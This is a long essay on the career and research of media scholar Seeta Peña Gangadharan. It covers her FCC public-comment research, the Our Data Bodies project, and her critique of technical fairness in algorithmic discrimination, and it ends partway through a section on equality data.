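# Seeta Peña Gangadharan: Career and Research from Stanford to the London School of Economics

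## Education and career from Stanford to the LSE

Seeta Peña Gangadharan is an associate professor in the media and communications department at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE). She studies what happens to marginalised groups, those with a history of economic, racial or political exclusion, when governments and companies collect data about them and act on it. These groups include poor people, people of colour and migrants. Much of the debate about artificial intelligence concerns bias in automated systems and the ethical frameworks meant to combat it, and Gangadharan criticises these frameworks. Her premise, in the words of her LSE profile, is that "data are people".

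Gangadharan came to this subject from her doctoral research on who gets a hearing when a US agency writes the rules for broadcasters. She had been working with media activists for years before she finished that research.

### Stanford, activism and a long doctorate

Gangadharan earned her first degree in international relations and communication at Stanford University. In LSE's *Spotlight On... Seeta Gangadharan*, an interview from the pandemic years, she says nobody would guess Stanford's influence on her from its reputation for "producing megalomaniac tech titans". She attributes that influence to a few professors who pushed her to combine scholarship with political practice. In her third year, one of them taught a course on modern thought and literature in which Gangadharan first read the postcolonial theorist Gayatri Spivak. She remembers wondering why Stanford did not have more professors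 like this woman, and whether she could be one herself.

She then took a master's degree in media and communications at the LSE. Her 2007 Stanford biography, quoted in SourceWatch's *Seeta Pena Gangadharan*, dates her involvement in independent media and media activism from 1995. She had worked as a research assistant at KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, and at the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank in London. She had also co-founded the Center for International Media Action and sat on its board.

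Her PhD in Stanford's Department of Communication took what she calls "a painful eight and a half years". She spent part of that time with groups such as Media Alliance, a local media activist organisation dating from the 1970s. She recalls writing in her PhD application that she did not intend to stay in academia. She was still a doctoral candidate in December 2007, but had "recently completed" the degree by the 2011 ISEA symposium on electronic art, according to the biography beside her *Panel Statement*. She must have started in about 2002 or a little earlier, around the time the fight she later studied broke out.

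### Who gets a hearing at the FCC

Gangadharan wanted to know what role public comments play at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, telephone and internet services in the United States. When the FCC wants to change a rule, it publishes a proposal and invites anyone to comment before its five commissioners vote.

Her main case was media ownership. The FCC had long limited how many stations one company could own, and in 2002 it opened the most comprehensive review of those limits in its history. Over ten months people filed more than half a million comments. The National Rifle Association and the liberal campaign group MoveOn separately had their members send a couple of million postcards, letters and emails against loosening the rules. The commissioners voted three to two to loosen them anyway. A year later a federal appeals court rejected parts of the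 decision, but Gangadharan notes in her 2014 essay for The Week, *The FCC gathered 3 million comments on net neutrality*, that the judges did not mention the public's comments. A later round brought more than 165,000 comments and six public hearings, which in her judgment had only a modest effect on the outcome.

For the dissertation she interviewed commissioners and a few career staff. They told her that rulemaking resembles a court proceeding, decided on systematic evidence rather than strength of feeling. One staff member said that ordinary people's comments were "usually expressions of opinion" and so did not need high-level review. Another described reading comments and guessing that the writer "is hallucinating". Kathleen Abernathy, one of the Republican commissioners, said that a rule "cannot be based on the number of complaints". Only the two Democrats, Michael Copps and Jonathan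 Adelstein, disagreed. They saw the stories people told at hearings as evidence of how a consolidated media market was failing its audiences.

Gangadharan wrote the essay while the FCC was considering net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic the same, and had received more than three million comments. She wanted the commission to admit that personal experience can be substantive and give it the same benefit of the doubt that regulators already give a company's customer service reports. She was not asking it to decide by counting comments, and Abernathy has a point that doing so would let whoever had the best mailing list determine the outcome.

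Gangadharan argues that the comments had little influence. Her interviews show convincingly how officials ranked what they read, but they show less about what decided the votes, since a Republican majority that favoured deregulation might have voted the same way whatever the comments said. *Inclusion or illusion?*, an independent study of the 2006–07 ownership hearings, supports her. It examines the structure of the hearings, the 732 public comments made at them and the order that followed, and finds that the FCC consistently hindered participation through short notice, inconvenient timing and a format that put the public second. If so, some of the trouble began before officials read any comments. Her pessimism about net neutrality looks overdone, because in February 2015 the FCC adopted the strong rules that most commenters seemed to want. But President Obama had publicly asked for the same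 thing, so the result is weak evidence that the comments had influence.

Her remedy draws on Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that political decisions are legitimate when they come from open, reasoned discussion among the people they affect. In *Public participation and agency discretion in rulemaking at the Federal Communications Commission* (2009), she argues that more participation may not be enough. People first have to form opinions and make them heard in public debate outside the agency. Officials then have to listen to that debate. If they do, they can use their discretion (the room for judgment that the law leaves them) to serve the public rather than a narrow interest. This view of bureaucrats is more generous than her background in activism might suggest.

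A few years later, Gangadharan (2013) developed the model further in *Toward a deliberative standard*, contrasting it with the communitarian view of participation, which generally stresses a community's shared values, and the pluralist view, which stresses competition between interests. Her deliberative model emphasizes how publics come into being, whether officials and citizens can both speak and listen, and "translation" between the places where discussion happens. For example, an advocacy group translates when it turns what people said at a town hall into a filing that the agency's lawyers can use. This model leads to the dissertation's central claim that inclusive forums inside the political system cannot make a policy legitimate by themselves. Civil society groups and media institutions outside the system have to relay what the public and decision-makers say to each other.

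The model's weakness is that it depends on officials who want to hear from the public, and most of those Gangadharan interviewed had explained why they did not. Her 2011 symposium talk was darker in tone. In it, she returned to Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, a classic essay on projects that pacify people without giving them power, and applied it to the electronic town halls and online briefing books then fashionable in American government.

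### *Online Deliberation* and media justice

While still a doctoral student, Gangadharan helped edit *Online Deliberation* (2009), a book about the hope that technology would repair democracy. Its thirty chapters cover software and websites for group discussion and decision making. The book grew out of a May 2005 conference at Stanford, where her coeditor, Todd Davies, taught in the Symbolic Systems Program. Gangadharan joined as coeditor in 2008 and wrote the closing chapter.

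In that chapter she asks what people in this field have in common, when some study elections and others build office software. She traces the political strand to theories of deliberative democracy and the general-purpose strand to artificial intelligence, decision support software, computer-supported teamwork and online learning. She then sorts the technologies by the level at which deliberation takes place. The lowest level is the agent, a program that reasons and reaches a decision with no human present. The next is applications, such as tools for voting, collaborative writing or mapping arguments. The highest is whole systems, which also include the organisations that recruit participants and run the discussion. All five of her political types, from government consultation sites to social networks, are systems. Classifying them this way seems right and fits what she was finding at the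 FCC, where the comment procedure mattered less than the institution around it.

The chapter also contains an early, modest passage on artificial intelligence. She observes that the formal languages behind "deliberative agents" have little in common with deliberation as democratic theorists understand it, but she includes these agents because they carry out a kind of reasoning. Elsewhere she warns that each model of democracy has its own criteria for success, so two people can disagree about whether the same website works.

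During these years she also worked on a history of the activists themselves. American campaigners against media consolidation fell into two broad camps. Media reformers fought mostly over policy, using petitions, lobbying and mass letters to the FCC, and built alliances across left and right. Media justice groups started from racial and class inequality. One of them, the Youth Media Council, described the approach in the magazine eGov as a framework for exposing structural racism and class oppression in the media system. The council wanted to win through local organising and to train people from marginalised communities as leaders. It also urged social justice groups to make media policy part of their core work, and media policy groups to take up racial and economic justice.

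*Building the case for change* (Gangadharan, 2009) compared how the media reform and media justice movements produce and use knowledge. *Media justice and communication rights* (Gangadharan, 2014) returned to media justice for a book on communication rights. Gangadharan contrasts two theories of how society changes. Reformers believe that better rules produce better media and that the public benefits. Media justice organisers doubt that the benefits will reach the most disadvantaged people unless those people hold some power in the movement. The two groups have worked together, but they will disagree about who should speak at a hearing and what counts as a win.

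### From broadband to data profiling

After Stanford, Gangadharan moved to Yale Law School for a postdoctoral post at the Information Society Project, a research centre on law and information technology. Her title there included "MacArthur Fellow", but this was part of the Yale post, not the MacArthur Foundation's well-known personal award. According to New America's *Seeta Peña Gangadharan*, she began working there on the tension between digital inclusion and data profiling.

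Digital inclusion covers policies and programmes that help people without internet access or skills to get online. Data profiling is the automated tracking and analysis of people's data to predict their behaviour, sort them or target them. The two are in tension because a programme that brings a poor family online also makes that family easier to track. Gangadharan accepts the value of broadband access and computer skills, but argues that inclusion means little unless privacy and data protection come with it.

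From 2011 to 2014 she was a senior research fellow at the Open Technology Institute, the technology policy programme of New America, a think tank in Washington, DC. She stayed four years instead of the two she had planned. In the Spotlight interview she describes working there as being "inside the belly of the beast" and says she left because she wanted to teach and do more intensive research.

Some of her work there was programme evaluation. She led a large study of federally funded efforts to get people in Philadelphia to adopt broadband, and she and her colleague Greta Byrum edited a set of journal articles calling for measures of success that include the views of the communities concerned. She also studied privacy and surveillance among people new to the internet, and linked present-day data profiling to pre-digital surveillance of poor people and communities of colour.

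She also organised the first annual Data & Civil Rights meeting with danah boyd of the Data & Society Research Institute, which studies the social effects of data-driven technology, and Corrine Yu of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American rights groups. The meeting addressed discrimination that arises from data. When an automated system produces such discrimination, it is usually called algorithmic discrimination, and much of her later work concerns the scope of that concept.

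### At the LSE

Gangadharan joined the LSE in 2015 as an assistant professor. The NYU Bernstein Conference's programme entry, *Seeta Peña Gangadharan* (2019), still lists her at that rank, while the Spotlight interview introduces her as an associate professor, so she was probably promoted between 2019 and the pandemic years.

The newest copy of her LSE profile, from 16 November 2026, lists her as convenor of two postgraduate courses, Media and Communication Governance and Technology and Justice. She also lectures on the department's team-taught courses in theory and research methods, and supervises doctoral students. She won the LSE Excellence in Education Prize in 2020. The students' union gave her its award for innovative teaching in 2017 and named her runner-up in 2019. She is also a visiting scholar at The New School, a university in New York, and an affiliate fellow of Yale's Information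 Society Project and of Data & Society.

Sources differ on her administrative posts. Data & Society's page *Seeta Peña Gangadharan*, in a copy from 26 June 2026, also lists her as deputy head of department for research and director of the master's programme in media and communications governance. The site already used the same wording in April 2024. Her LSE profile of November 2026 lists neither post. She may have handed them on, or the LSE may leave such posts out of its staff profiles, so the safest reading is that she held both in 2024. LSE's *Blogs* page from July 2024 also lists her as director of Media@LSE, the department's research blog. She was an external evaluator for the 2022 Just Tech Fellowship, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Seeta Peña Gangadharan*.

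Private foundations and the US government have funded Gangadharan's research. Her funders include the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations, the Digital Trust Foundation and a Stanford centre on philanthropy. The federal Institute of Museum and Library Services funded a project on privacy and data literacy in libraries, and the Department of Commerce's broadband programme, which aimed to get people online, also supported her work. She has documented the risks of being online and now co-leads two projects on them, Our Data Bodies in the United States and Justice, Equity, and Technology in Europe.

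## Field research in American communities and Our Data Bodies

Gangadharan did two long field studies on the tension between digital inclusion and data profiling in practice. In 2012 and 2013, while at the Open Technology Institute, she observed adults learning to use computers and worked with the staff who taught them. From 2015 she helped run Our Data Bodies, in which organisers and academics interviewed residents of poor neighbourhoods in three cities about the data that governments and companies hold on them.

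Both projects used participatory action research, in which researchers design and carry out a study with the people it concerns and try to produce something those people can use. The method suits subjects such as welfare and police records, which people have good reason not to discuss with a stranger. But it gives the partner organisations influence over what the researchers ask and whom they meet, which makes the findings harder to generalise.

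### Learning to go online

The United States was spending heavily on digital inclusion at the time. In 2009 Congress had created a broadband programme that put about $450 million into public computer centres and digital literacy classes, mainly to create jobs. Poor people also had less and less choice about going online. By 2012, 80 percent of Fortune 500 companies took job applications only over the internet.

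Surveys suggested that privacy concerns were a minor reason people stayed offline. Most ranked privacy well below cost or lack of interest, although one FCC study ranked it third. In *The downside of digital inclusion*, Gangadharan (2015) argues that such surveys miss people who go online despite their worries because they have to. For example, a survey of non-users would not include someone who distrusts a website but needs the unemployment form on it.

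Gangadharan spent eighteen months with four organisations in large north-eastern cities: a citywide computer training centre, a senior centre, a local social movement organisation and a big public library system. All four mainly served low-income communities of colour, including immigrants. A fifth group, which taught digital storytelling and computer skills to students and immigrants, had agreed to take part but ran out of money and closed.

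Gangadharan sat in on 17 classes, with 40 adult students and 5 teachers in total. She also held discussions with more than 100 staff members and, because one organisation wanted them, some one-to-one interviews. With the staff she produced three tools for teaching privacy. She estimates conservatively that each staff member dealt with at least 40 learners a year, or 4,000 in all, but this is a measure of the staff's experience and not a sample of learners. Much of what she reports about learners comes second-hand from staff, who probably remembered the striking cases best. Where she could, she checked their accounts against what learners said.

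The teachers had little material on privacy. The federal website digitalliteracy.gov, launched in 2011, collected teaching resources from agencies, charities and companies, and Gangadharan reviewed all of them twice. In January 2012, 8 of the 452 resources dealt with privacy, and in March 2013, 11 of 477 did, just over 2 percent. None dealt with surveillance or data profiling. By then the site also had 42 resources on youth safety and 20 on digital security, but a teacher who relied on it would have found nothing to warn students about profiling by the companies whose services they were signing up for. Gangadharan leaves open whether neglect or intent explains the gap.

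The students were mostly hopeful. When a library teacher asked what the internet was for, most of them talked about finding information or looking for a job. They mentioned their worries in passing, and worried most about the parts of government they already dealt with, such as the welfare office. So few students wanted to do an exercise in emailing a local official that the training centre made it optional. One instructor explained that "people are afraid they're going to get on a list".

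Some of the suspicion was mistaken. Library patrons who could not open the unemployment website accused the library of censorship, but the Department of Labor's servers were at fault. Gangadharan was surprised that nobody mentioned national security surveillance. She attributes this to the long history of officials monitoring poor people, for whom government surveillance therefore has a more local meaning. That may be right, but she also did most of her fieldwork before June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency were widely reported.

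Companies worried the students less, though many students had a fair idea of what the companies were doing. When pop-up advertisements interrupted a search exercise at the library, one student said, "Nothing is free in this country." But many could not tell an advertisement from the rest of a page, and instructors at the training centre described sponsored search results as "more informative".

### The résumé and the arrest record

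A man at the library needed a résumé for a prospective employer. He searched for help and picked a "free" résumé service from the advertisements. He entered his job history and contact details over several pages, and on the last page the service demanded payment for the finished document. Someone with a credit card would have paid a few dollars and sent off the application, but he had no money, so he left without a résumé, and the company had his personal information.

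Gangadharan does not trace what the company did with the data, but she reports what followed in another case. A student at the training centre clicked on a link in an email about job searches and entered a date of birth, address and phone number. The student then received incessant calls pressing them to register for a distance-learning course.

The other main case began when an instructor at the training centre searched Google for a student's name during a class exercise, and one of the top results was her arrest record from twenty years earlier. The record was accurate, and nobody had tricked her into giving anything away. But she now knew that employers who searched for her name would see it, and Gangadharan notes that challenging such a result is complicated and sometimes futile. The instructor later saw this as a chance to teach students "that there's information out there about them".

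The man's résumé is stronger evidence than the woman's arrest record that going online exposes people to harm, because he lost control of his data by using the internet. Her record existed before she took the class, and the class arguably helped her by showing her the problem. Employers could have found the record even if she had never gone online, which makes it harder to treat privacy as a matter of personal choice.

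Gangadharan calls these students' internet access "privacy poor, surveillance rich" broadband. It gave companies and agencies many ways to watch the students, who had few ways to prevent it. Teachers told them to log out of email at the end of a session but did not mention other services, and staying logged in makes it easier to build a profile of someone. Job sites required real names. Students clicked past privacy policies even when the teacher had advised them to read carefully, and someone who struggles to type a web address cannot be expected to install privacy software.

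Gangadharan acknowledges that better-off people also ignore privacy policies, but her learners often had an urgent need and nowhere else to go. Some applied for welfare at the last minute and gave library staff their email passwords, credit card numbers or social security numbers to complete the application. Most of those who were anxious carried on, and one of them concluded, "You're just going to have to live with it." A few refused, including a man at the social movement organisation who said "This is too much" and gave up on a Gmail account when Google asked for his mobile number.

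Gangadharan says she did not design the study to show systematic effects. A study of forty students can show that such problems occur and how, but not how often. She did not follow the students afterwards, compare them with people who stayed offline, or count the jobs they found. The downside in her title is real, but we cannot tell from her evidence whether it outweighs the benefits, and she never suggests that people would do better without the internet.

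Gangadharan blamed policy rather than the teachers. In her view, digital inclusion programmes had neglected privacy, and funders of new privacy tools had not considered beginners. Privacy law relied on notice and consent, which assumes that everyone can read a privacy policy and weigh it up. She put most hope in reforming digital inclusion policy so that the staff who teach people to go online could also answer their questions about surveillance. She argued that the FCC already had the legal authority to make privacy and security core features of its broadband efforts. She had made a shorter version of the case in a 2013 commentary. *Joining the Surveillance Society?*, a summary by the American communications policy organisation Benton, adds that she wanted developers to make privacy tools easier to use.

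Training staff looks cheap and worthwhile, and a trained librarian could have found the man a free résumé template, but training would have done little about the arrest record. It is also odd that Gangadharan relied on the FCC, given what its officials had told her about public comments. The FCC adopted broadband privacy rules in 2016, and Congress repealed them the following year. The rules covered internet providers, so they would not have stopped a résumé website from keeping what people typed into it.

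### Starting Our Data Bodies

The article drew on the work of Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist at the University at Albany who had studied how poor and working-class women encounter technology at work and in the welfare office. Eubanks and Gangadharan also edited *Data and Discrimination* (2014) with Solon Barocas, which grew out of a conference session Gangadharan had organised. In July 2015 the two women began a three-year study with Joseph Turow, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania. Eubanks's *Curriculum vitae* (2021) lists the study under its original title, "Between Resignation and Resilience", with a grant of $703,600.

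The plan combined participatory research in three cities with a nationally representative survey. The local partners were the Center for Community Transitions in Charlotte, North Carolina; Allied Media Projects, which supports community media, in Detroit; and the Los Angeles Community Action Network and Stop LAPD Spying, a coalition against police surveillance, in Los Angeles. The researchers wanted to know how much control poor people felt they had over their data in areas such as housing, public assistance, employment and criminal justice.

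Five people ran the city research under the name Our Data Bodies. Gangadharan and Eubanks were the academics, while Tamika Lewis in Charlotte, Tawana Petty in Detroit and Mariella Saba in Los Angeles worked in the communities concerned. The Social Science Research Council's *Virginia Eubanks* calls Eubanks a founding member. Gangadharan's LSE profile says that she co-leads the project, and her 2019 NYU Bernstein Conference biography calls her a "Research Justice Organizer". Neither calls her a co-founder, though she has a fair claim to the title because she helped lead the project under its first grant.

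That grant came from the Digital Trust Foundation, which was created as a result of a class action against Facebook. LSE writes that Facebook set up the foundation after losing the case, but the company settled. According to Justia's *Lane, et al v. Facebook, Inc., et al* (2012), the plaintiffs complained about Beacon, a programme that updated members' Facebook profiles with what they did on other companies' websites, without their knowledge or approval. The settlement was worth $9.5 million. One issue on appeal was that a Facebook employee sat on the board of the organisation that would distribute the money.

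The US Supreme Court let the settlement stand, and IAPP's *Facebook settlement means Digital Trust Foundation is off to the races* puts the amount set aside for work on online privacy at $6 million. Gangadharan, Eubanks and Turow's grant was nearly 12 percent of that amount. Our Data Bodies also received money from the Mozilla Foundation, the Media Democracy Fund and the Institute of International Education. The project is openly hostile to large technology companies, and its link to Facebook does not seem to have softened that stance.

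### The interviews and the national survey

By the summer of 2018 the team had completed nearly 135 in-depth interviews in the three cities. In *Reclaiming our data*, the interim report for Detroit, Petty, Saba and colleagues (2018) write that people across the interviews gave up data because they had no other way to get food, housing or other necessities. They connected data collection with losing public benefits, insecure housing, missed job opportunities and trouble with the police. They also talked about separation from their families through prison, immigration detention, deportation or foster care.

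Some of this is close to what Gangadharan had seen in the computer classes. Petty and colleagues say in the interim report that data follows people around whether it is an error or something they have overcome, which fits the case of the woman with the old arrest record. Resignation appears again, this time alongside resistance. A new finding is that interviewees wanted privacy but also wanted institutions to see and hear them "as whole human beings". Giving people more power to hide their data would therefore meet only part of what they were asking for, because a benefits office that knows less about an applicant may still treat her as a case number.

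Participatory interviews are a good way to learn how a system works for the people subject to it. A caseworker's database will show that an application failed, but the applicant can explain that she left out a document because she was afraid of who else would read it. Interviewers from the neighbourhood are more likely than a polling company to hear such explanations. People may also mention harms that the researchers had not thought to ask about.

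Interviews are much weaker evidence of how common an experience is or what caused it. Someone who loses a flat may blame a tenant database when the landlord never looked at one, and an interviewer usually cannot check. Petty and colleagues also claim that data stays with their interviewees far longer than with more advantaged groups. This is plausible, but interviews in marginalised neighbourhoods cannot show it without a comparison group. The team also had a theory before the interviews began. Gangadharan's 2015 article had already quoted Hamid Khan of Stop LAPD Spying on the "feedback loop of injustice", and the interim report's findings include a similar loop. Khan may well have been right, but the findings support him less strongly than if researchers with no such expectation had found the same thing.

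The survey planned in 2015 could have filled some of these gaps. Turow, Hennessy and colleagues almost certainly report it in *Divided We Feel* (2018), since they had the same funder and thank both Gangadharan and Eubanks for advice. But the focus had changed from how poor people understand their rights over data to how Americans in general feel about surveillance that falls mostly on the poor.

A polling company telephoned 1,499 adults in January and February 2018 and described real-life situations, such as the government monitoring what people buy with food stamps. For each situation, respondents chose between paired feelings, such as happy or sad and safe or threatened. Politics predicted the answers far better than income, age, gender or race. For example, 69 percent of Democrats said employers' use of credit histories in hiring made them angry, compared with 42 percent of Republicans.

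People on low incomes were somewhat more negative than richer people with the same politics, but politics remained the main predictor even among those whose families had been through hardships that made them vulnerable to this kind of surveillance. This makes it harder to treat the Our Data Bodies interviews as representative of poor Americans. The project found its interviewees in three cities, working with organisations that in some cases campaign against surveillance. A conservative in a poor rural county might have the same experience with food stamps and feel quite differently about it. The harms are no less real, since people can suffer from a system they approve of, but shared experience may not produce the political agreement the organisers hope for.

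An earlier survey with the same funder supports Gangadharan more directly. Data & Society (2017) had pollsters question 3,000 adults in English and Spanish in late 2015. Turow and colleagues summarise the results: people in households earning under $30,000 a year worried more than richer people about the loss or theft of their information and knew less about how others use it. Gangadharan had seen the same combination in her classes. Data & Society also found that several disadvantaged groups relied disproportionately on mobile devices to get online, so her account of library terminals and classroom computers already left out much of how poor people use the internet.

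### The Digital Defense Playbook

The team had always meant to turn the research into teaching material. *Digital defense playbook* (2018), by Gangadharan, Petty, Lewis and Saba, is a workbook in English and Spanish for community groups that want to run their own workshops on data and surveillance. It contains group activities with instructions for leading them, tip sheets, reflections and stories from the three cities.

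Allied Media Projects describes how the interviews became a workbook. In Charlotte, after a conference in 2017, Lewis condensed what interviewees and workshop participants had told her into quick tips about data and algorithmic systems. In Los Angeles, Saba had spent a year in discussions with the two partner groups and residents of Skid Row, a district with a large homeless population. These discussions led to "Power Not Paranoia", the approach to community defence on which the workbook's teaching is based. Later in 2017, Petty, Lewis and Gangadharan took drafts to another event, where engineers and academics with little experience of racial or economic justice work also responded well.

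"Power Not Paranoia" addresses the risk that telling people in detail how closely the police and the welfare office watch them will only frighten them. Gangadharan had already met students who would not email the mayor. The workbook was meant to help people discuss profiling in ways that ease the emotional and physical toll, and then use those discussions to organise together. In 2015 she had recommended privacy lessons in which a better-informed teacher helps a learner make safer choices. By 2018 she and her coauthors were asking communities to challenge the systems themselves.

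Gangadharan and colleagues also wanted to show the difference between being safe and being secure. Detroit Community Technology Project's *Data Justice* gives a local example. The organisation, whose data justice director belonged to the Our Data Bodies team, offered training based on the workbook. It argues that treating surveillance as safety has made people less safe, and that stronger neighbourhood relationships and resources would protect them better. It worked with another local group to map data on Project Green Light, which feeds video from cameras at Detroit businesses to the police. Neither Allied Media Projects nor the Detroit project reports what people did differently after a workshop, so it is hard to say how well the exercises work.

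The project has since become smaller and more international. *Our Data Bodies*, a 2023–2025 entry in the database of the arts organisation InterAccess, describes a collective of four people of colour in the United States, Britain and South Africa, where it has begun building coalitions. The entry dates the work from 2016, perhaps because the interviews started later than the grant. Eubanks appears to have left, since the Social Science Research Council refers to her membership in the past tense. Allied Media Projects' *Our Data Bodies (ODB)* was still inviting donations in August 2026. It describes continuing research, publishing and support for local groups but mentions no specific study or event from 2025 or 2026.

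## Interviews with European rights groups and the critique of technical fairness

Gangadharan first set out the problem of discrimination through data in 2014, the year her essay collection *Data and Discrimination* appeared. danah boyd of Data & Society and two colleagues contributed an essay on the networked nature of algorithmic discrimination. By then, critics were using "discrimination" for many different wrongs, and her co-editor Barocas tried to distinguish them in *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*.

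In the New York Times' *Is Big Data Spreading Inequality?* (2014), Gangadharan argued that big data could help lenders, employers and marketers discriminate. Jake Rosenberg of the lending company LendUp replied that new kinds of data let firms like his lend to people with little credit history. Maurice Mitchell, a New York civic organiser, said that data can also expose discrimination. Three years later, European rights groups made much the same point to her.

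Participants in that debate started from the technology and asked whom it might hurt. *Data & Civil Rights*, a primer Gangadharan co-wrote in October 2014 (Rosenblat, Wikelius and colleagues 2014), instead opens with the fact that people of colour make up 30 percent of the American population and 60 percent of its prisoners, before turning to big data.

In *Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination*, Gangadharan and Niklas (2019) argue for starting there. Jędrzej Niklas, who studies how governments use data, worked with her at the LSE. By "decentering technology" they mean treating technology as one means of discrimination among many, not as its source.

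### What technical fairness leaves out

Technical fairness is the attempt to prevent algorithmic discrimination by changing data, models or decision rules. It responds to real failures, such as one that Niklas and Gangadharan recall in a blog post. St George's Medical School in Britain screened applicants with a program modelled on past selection decisions, and the program reproduced their bias against women and people with non-European names. An engineer could correct the data or adjust the program until its results met some definition of fairness.

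Fairness has many definitions. The blog post cites a risk score used in American courts. The news organisation ProPublica found that the score wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Equalising that error rate can conflict with other reasonable measures of fairness.

Suppose a score predicts reoffending in two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in the first group will reoffend but only 20 in the second. In both groups, the score flags 80 percent of the people who will reoffend, and 80 percent of the people it flags do reoffend. By those two measures it treats the groups alike. But it also flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend, and only 4 of the 80 in the second, so people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group. When the underlying rates differ, no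 imperfect score can equalise all three measures, so someone has to make a political choice about which ones to equalise.

Gangadharan and Niklas complain that fairness researchers seldom state which view of equality they rely on. A better definition would not satisfy them either, because some views of equality require new laws or institutional rules, and others require people to change how they treat those who are different from them. A computer's decision rule can do little to bring about these changes. Gangadharan and Niklas also argue that the techniques of discrimination change while the targets stay the same. For example, a landlord who gives up a biased screening program can go back to turning people away at the door.

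Gangadharan and Niklas credit the technical work with filling a gap, since legal and sociological theories of discrimination have rarely covered technology. They also criticise data justice, a field closer to their own politics. Data justice scholars ask what purpose equality serves, while fairness researchers try to define it, but Gangadharan and Niklas think both fields keep technology at the centre. Hoffmann published a related critique, *Where fairness fails* (2019), in the same journal that year. Hoffmann argues that work on fairness has inherited a focus on individual bad actors, and so does not address the hierarchy that creates advantaged and disadvantaged people.

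The claim that technical fairness is insufficient seems right, but it is also fairly easy to defend, and Gangadharan and Niklas name no researcher in the article who believes a fair model would be enough. They also make a more ambitious claim, that technology plays a secondary part in injustice, and draw on the American philosopher Nancy Fraser to support it.

### Fraser's three injustices and a kindergarten form

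Fraser distinguishes three kinds of injustice. Maldistribution is economic and occurs when people lack the money, goods or services they need. Misrecognition is cultural and occurs when institutions or customs treat a group as inferior. Misrepresentation is political and occurs when people have no proper say in decisions that affect them. Each prevents what Fraser calls participatory parity, the ability of everyone to take part in society on equal terms. She calls the present "abnormal" because people who argue about justice no longer agree on which of these problems matters most. She argues that the problems are linked and that no single remedy is enough.

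One case in the article concerns PESEL, the Polish personal identity number, which gives access to many public services. Migrants from Ukraine and Belarus often have trouble getting one, even when they live in Poland legally. An interviewee asked the researchers to imagine a migrant mother enrolling her child in nursery or kindergarten. The online form will not accept a child without a PESEL. She types in her own number, hoping the form has simply failed, and learns that the deadline is the next day. The city helpline tells her she cannot qualify this way. She goes to the kindergarten to explain in broken Polish, and somebody says, "Ah… you are not from Poland?"

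The lost kindergarten place is an example of maldistribution, as perhaps is the work the mother cannot take without it. The form that assumes every child is Polish and the remark at the kindergarten are examples of misrecognition. Misrepresentation requires more inference because the interviewee did not raise it, but migrants from Ukraine and Belarus cannot vote in Poland and have little influence over how a city designs its enrolment system.

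Statistical fairness cannot help here because the form makes no prediction, but a simple technical fix would help this family a lot. If the form accepted a passport number, the child could enrol. Gangadharan and Niklas acknowledge that technology is central to both the problem and the solution in such cases, but they trace the harm to a longer social history. The fix would not change how staff speak to foreigners or why legal residents struggle to get the number the form now requires. Still, I would not call the fix secondary for a mother with a deadline the next day.

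Fraser's theory traces injustice to class, status and political institutions. It has no category for technology, so anyone who uses it to sort cases will find technology secondary, whatever the cases are like. The theory clarifies what decentering technology means, but it can't provide evidence that technology matters less than other causes.

### The interviews

Gangadharan and Niklas wanted to find out whether anyone in European civil society already thought this way. They listed 50 organisations, using grant lists and existing networks, and interviewed 30 people at 28 of them between August 2017 and March 2018. The Open Society Foundations funded the work. *Between Antidiscrimination and Data* (Gangadharan and Niklas, 2018) reported the first results in May 2018, and the 2019 article analyses the same interviews.

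Nine of the organisations represented particular communities, such as Roma, migrants or LGBTQ people. Eight were general human rights groups, seven worked on digital or consumer rights, and four on poverty. They included Liberty, Privacy International and the European Roma Rights Centre. Five came from Britain, five from Poland, and nine worked at European or international level.

The researchers had to change their questions early on because their four pilot interviewees did not understand the terms "algorithmic discrimination" and "data-driven discrimination", or did not identify with them. The researchers instead asked about technology, data and discrimination in general, and brought up automated systems in follow-up questions. In a few interviews they described hypothetical systems to prompt discussion.

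This was sensible, but the researchers' scenarios may have influenced some of the worries people later expressed. Few people mentioned algorithms unprompted, which is good evidence of low awareness.

### Particular communities and "everyone"

Most interviewees talked about ordinary databases rather than prediction and scoring. In 2013 the Swedish press revealed that police in the Skåne region kept an electronic register of more than 4,000 Roma, including 1,000 children. At least 70 officers had access to it. The first compensation decision offered each person 5,000 kronor for the misuse of their data but nothing for the ethnic discrimination. John Stauffer of Civil Rights Defenders, which took the case to court, said that for the Roma "the ethnic aspect was the important one, the serious one". Courts later recognised the discrimination in two judgments and awarded compensation.

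The register supports the case for decentering technology better than the PESEL form does. The police did not need sophisticated technology to create the register, and better technology would not have made it acceptable. Treating it purely as a data protection problem also overlooked what its victims most objected to.

Other groups told similar stories. In Britain, the National Health Service had passed data on more than 1,200 migrants to the Home Office for immigration enforcement. Fizza Qureshi of the Migrants' Rights Network said people were now putting off treatment until they had no choice. In Warsaw, charities had stopped a plan for a database of homeless people, which the police and courts could have searched.

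Anti-poverty groups worried about automating welfare, but they saw it as a continuation of what their clients already faced. One interviewee said that staff at employment offices "behaved kind of like computers", although a claimant could at least hope to appeal to their conscience. The interviewee also asked whether the aim of an automated system would be to deny benefits to as many people as possible. This is a better objection to technical fairness than much of the theory offers, because a system could refuse claims at the same rate in every ethnic group and still leave thousands of people without money they are entitled to.

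Digital rights groups talked instead about mass surveillance, careless companies and European data protection law, and described the harm as falling on everyone. Their examples of algorithmic discrimination usually came from the United States. One interviewee explained that privacy and free speech can win support across party lines, whereas opposing discrimination is a progressive cause, and said "we don't feel that we have a mandate to speak out against racism". Gangadharan recognised the same division she had described between American media reformers and media justice groups.

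The groups that knew most about data said little about discrimination, while those with the most knowledge of discrimination had other priorities, such as violence and exclusion from jobs, which happen without computers. One minority-rights advocate called algorithmic discrimination "very sublime, sophisticated" and said there was already a lot of work to do.

### The dispute over equality data

More than a third of the organisations took "data and discrimination" to mean equality data, which are statistics on marginalised groups. They wanted these statistics to reveal unequal treatment and support demands for change. An interviewee who worked with Roma had visited special schools where about 90 percent of the pupils were obviously Romani. The director would say the school did not know the number because it was not allowed to collect such data. Segregation is hard to prove in court without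 a figure. The Romanian census misses an estimated one million Roma, partly because people fear the consequences of identifying themselves, and the government has planned budgets using the census figure.

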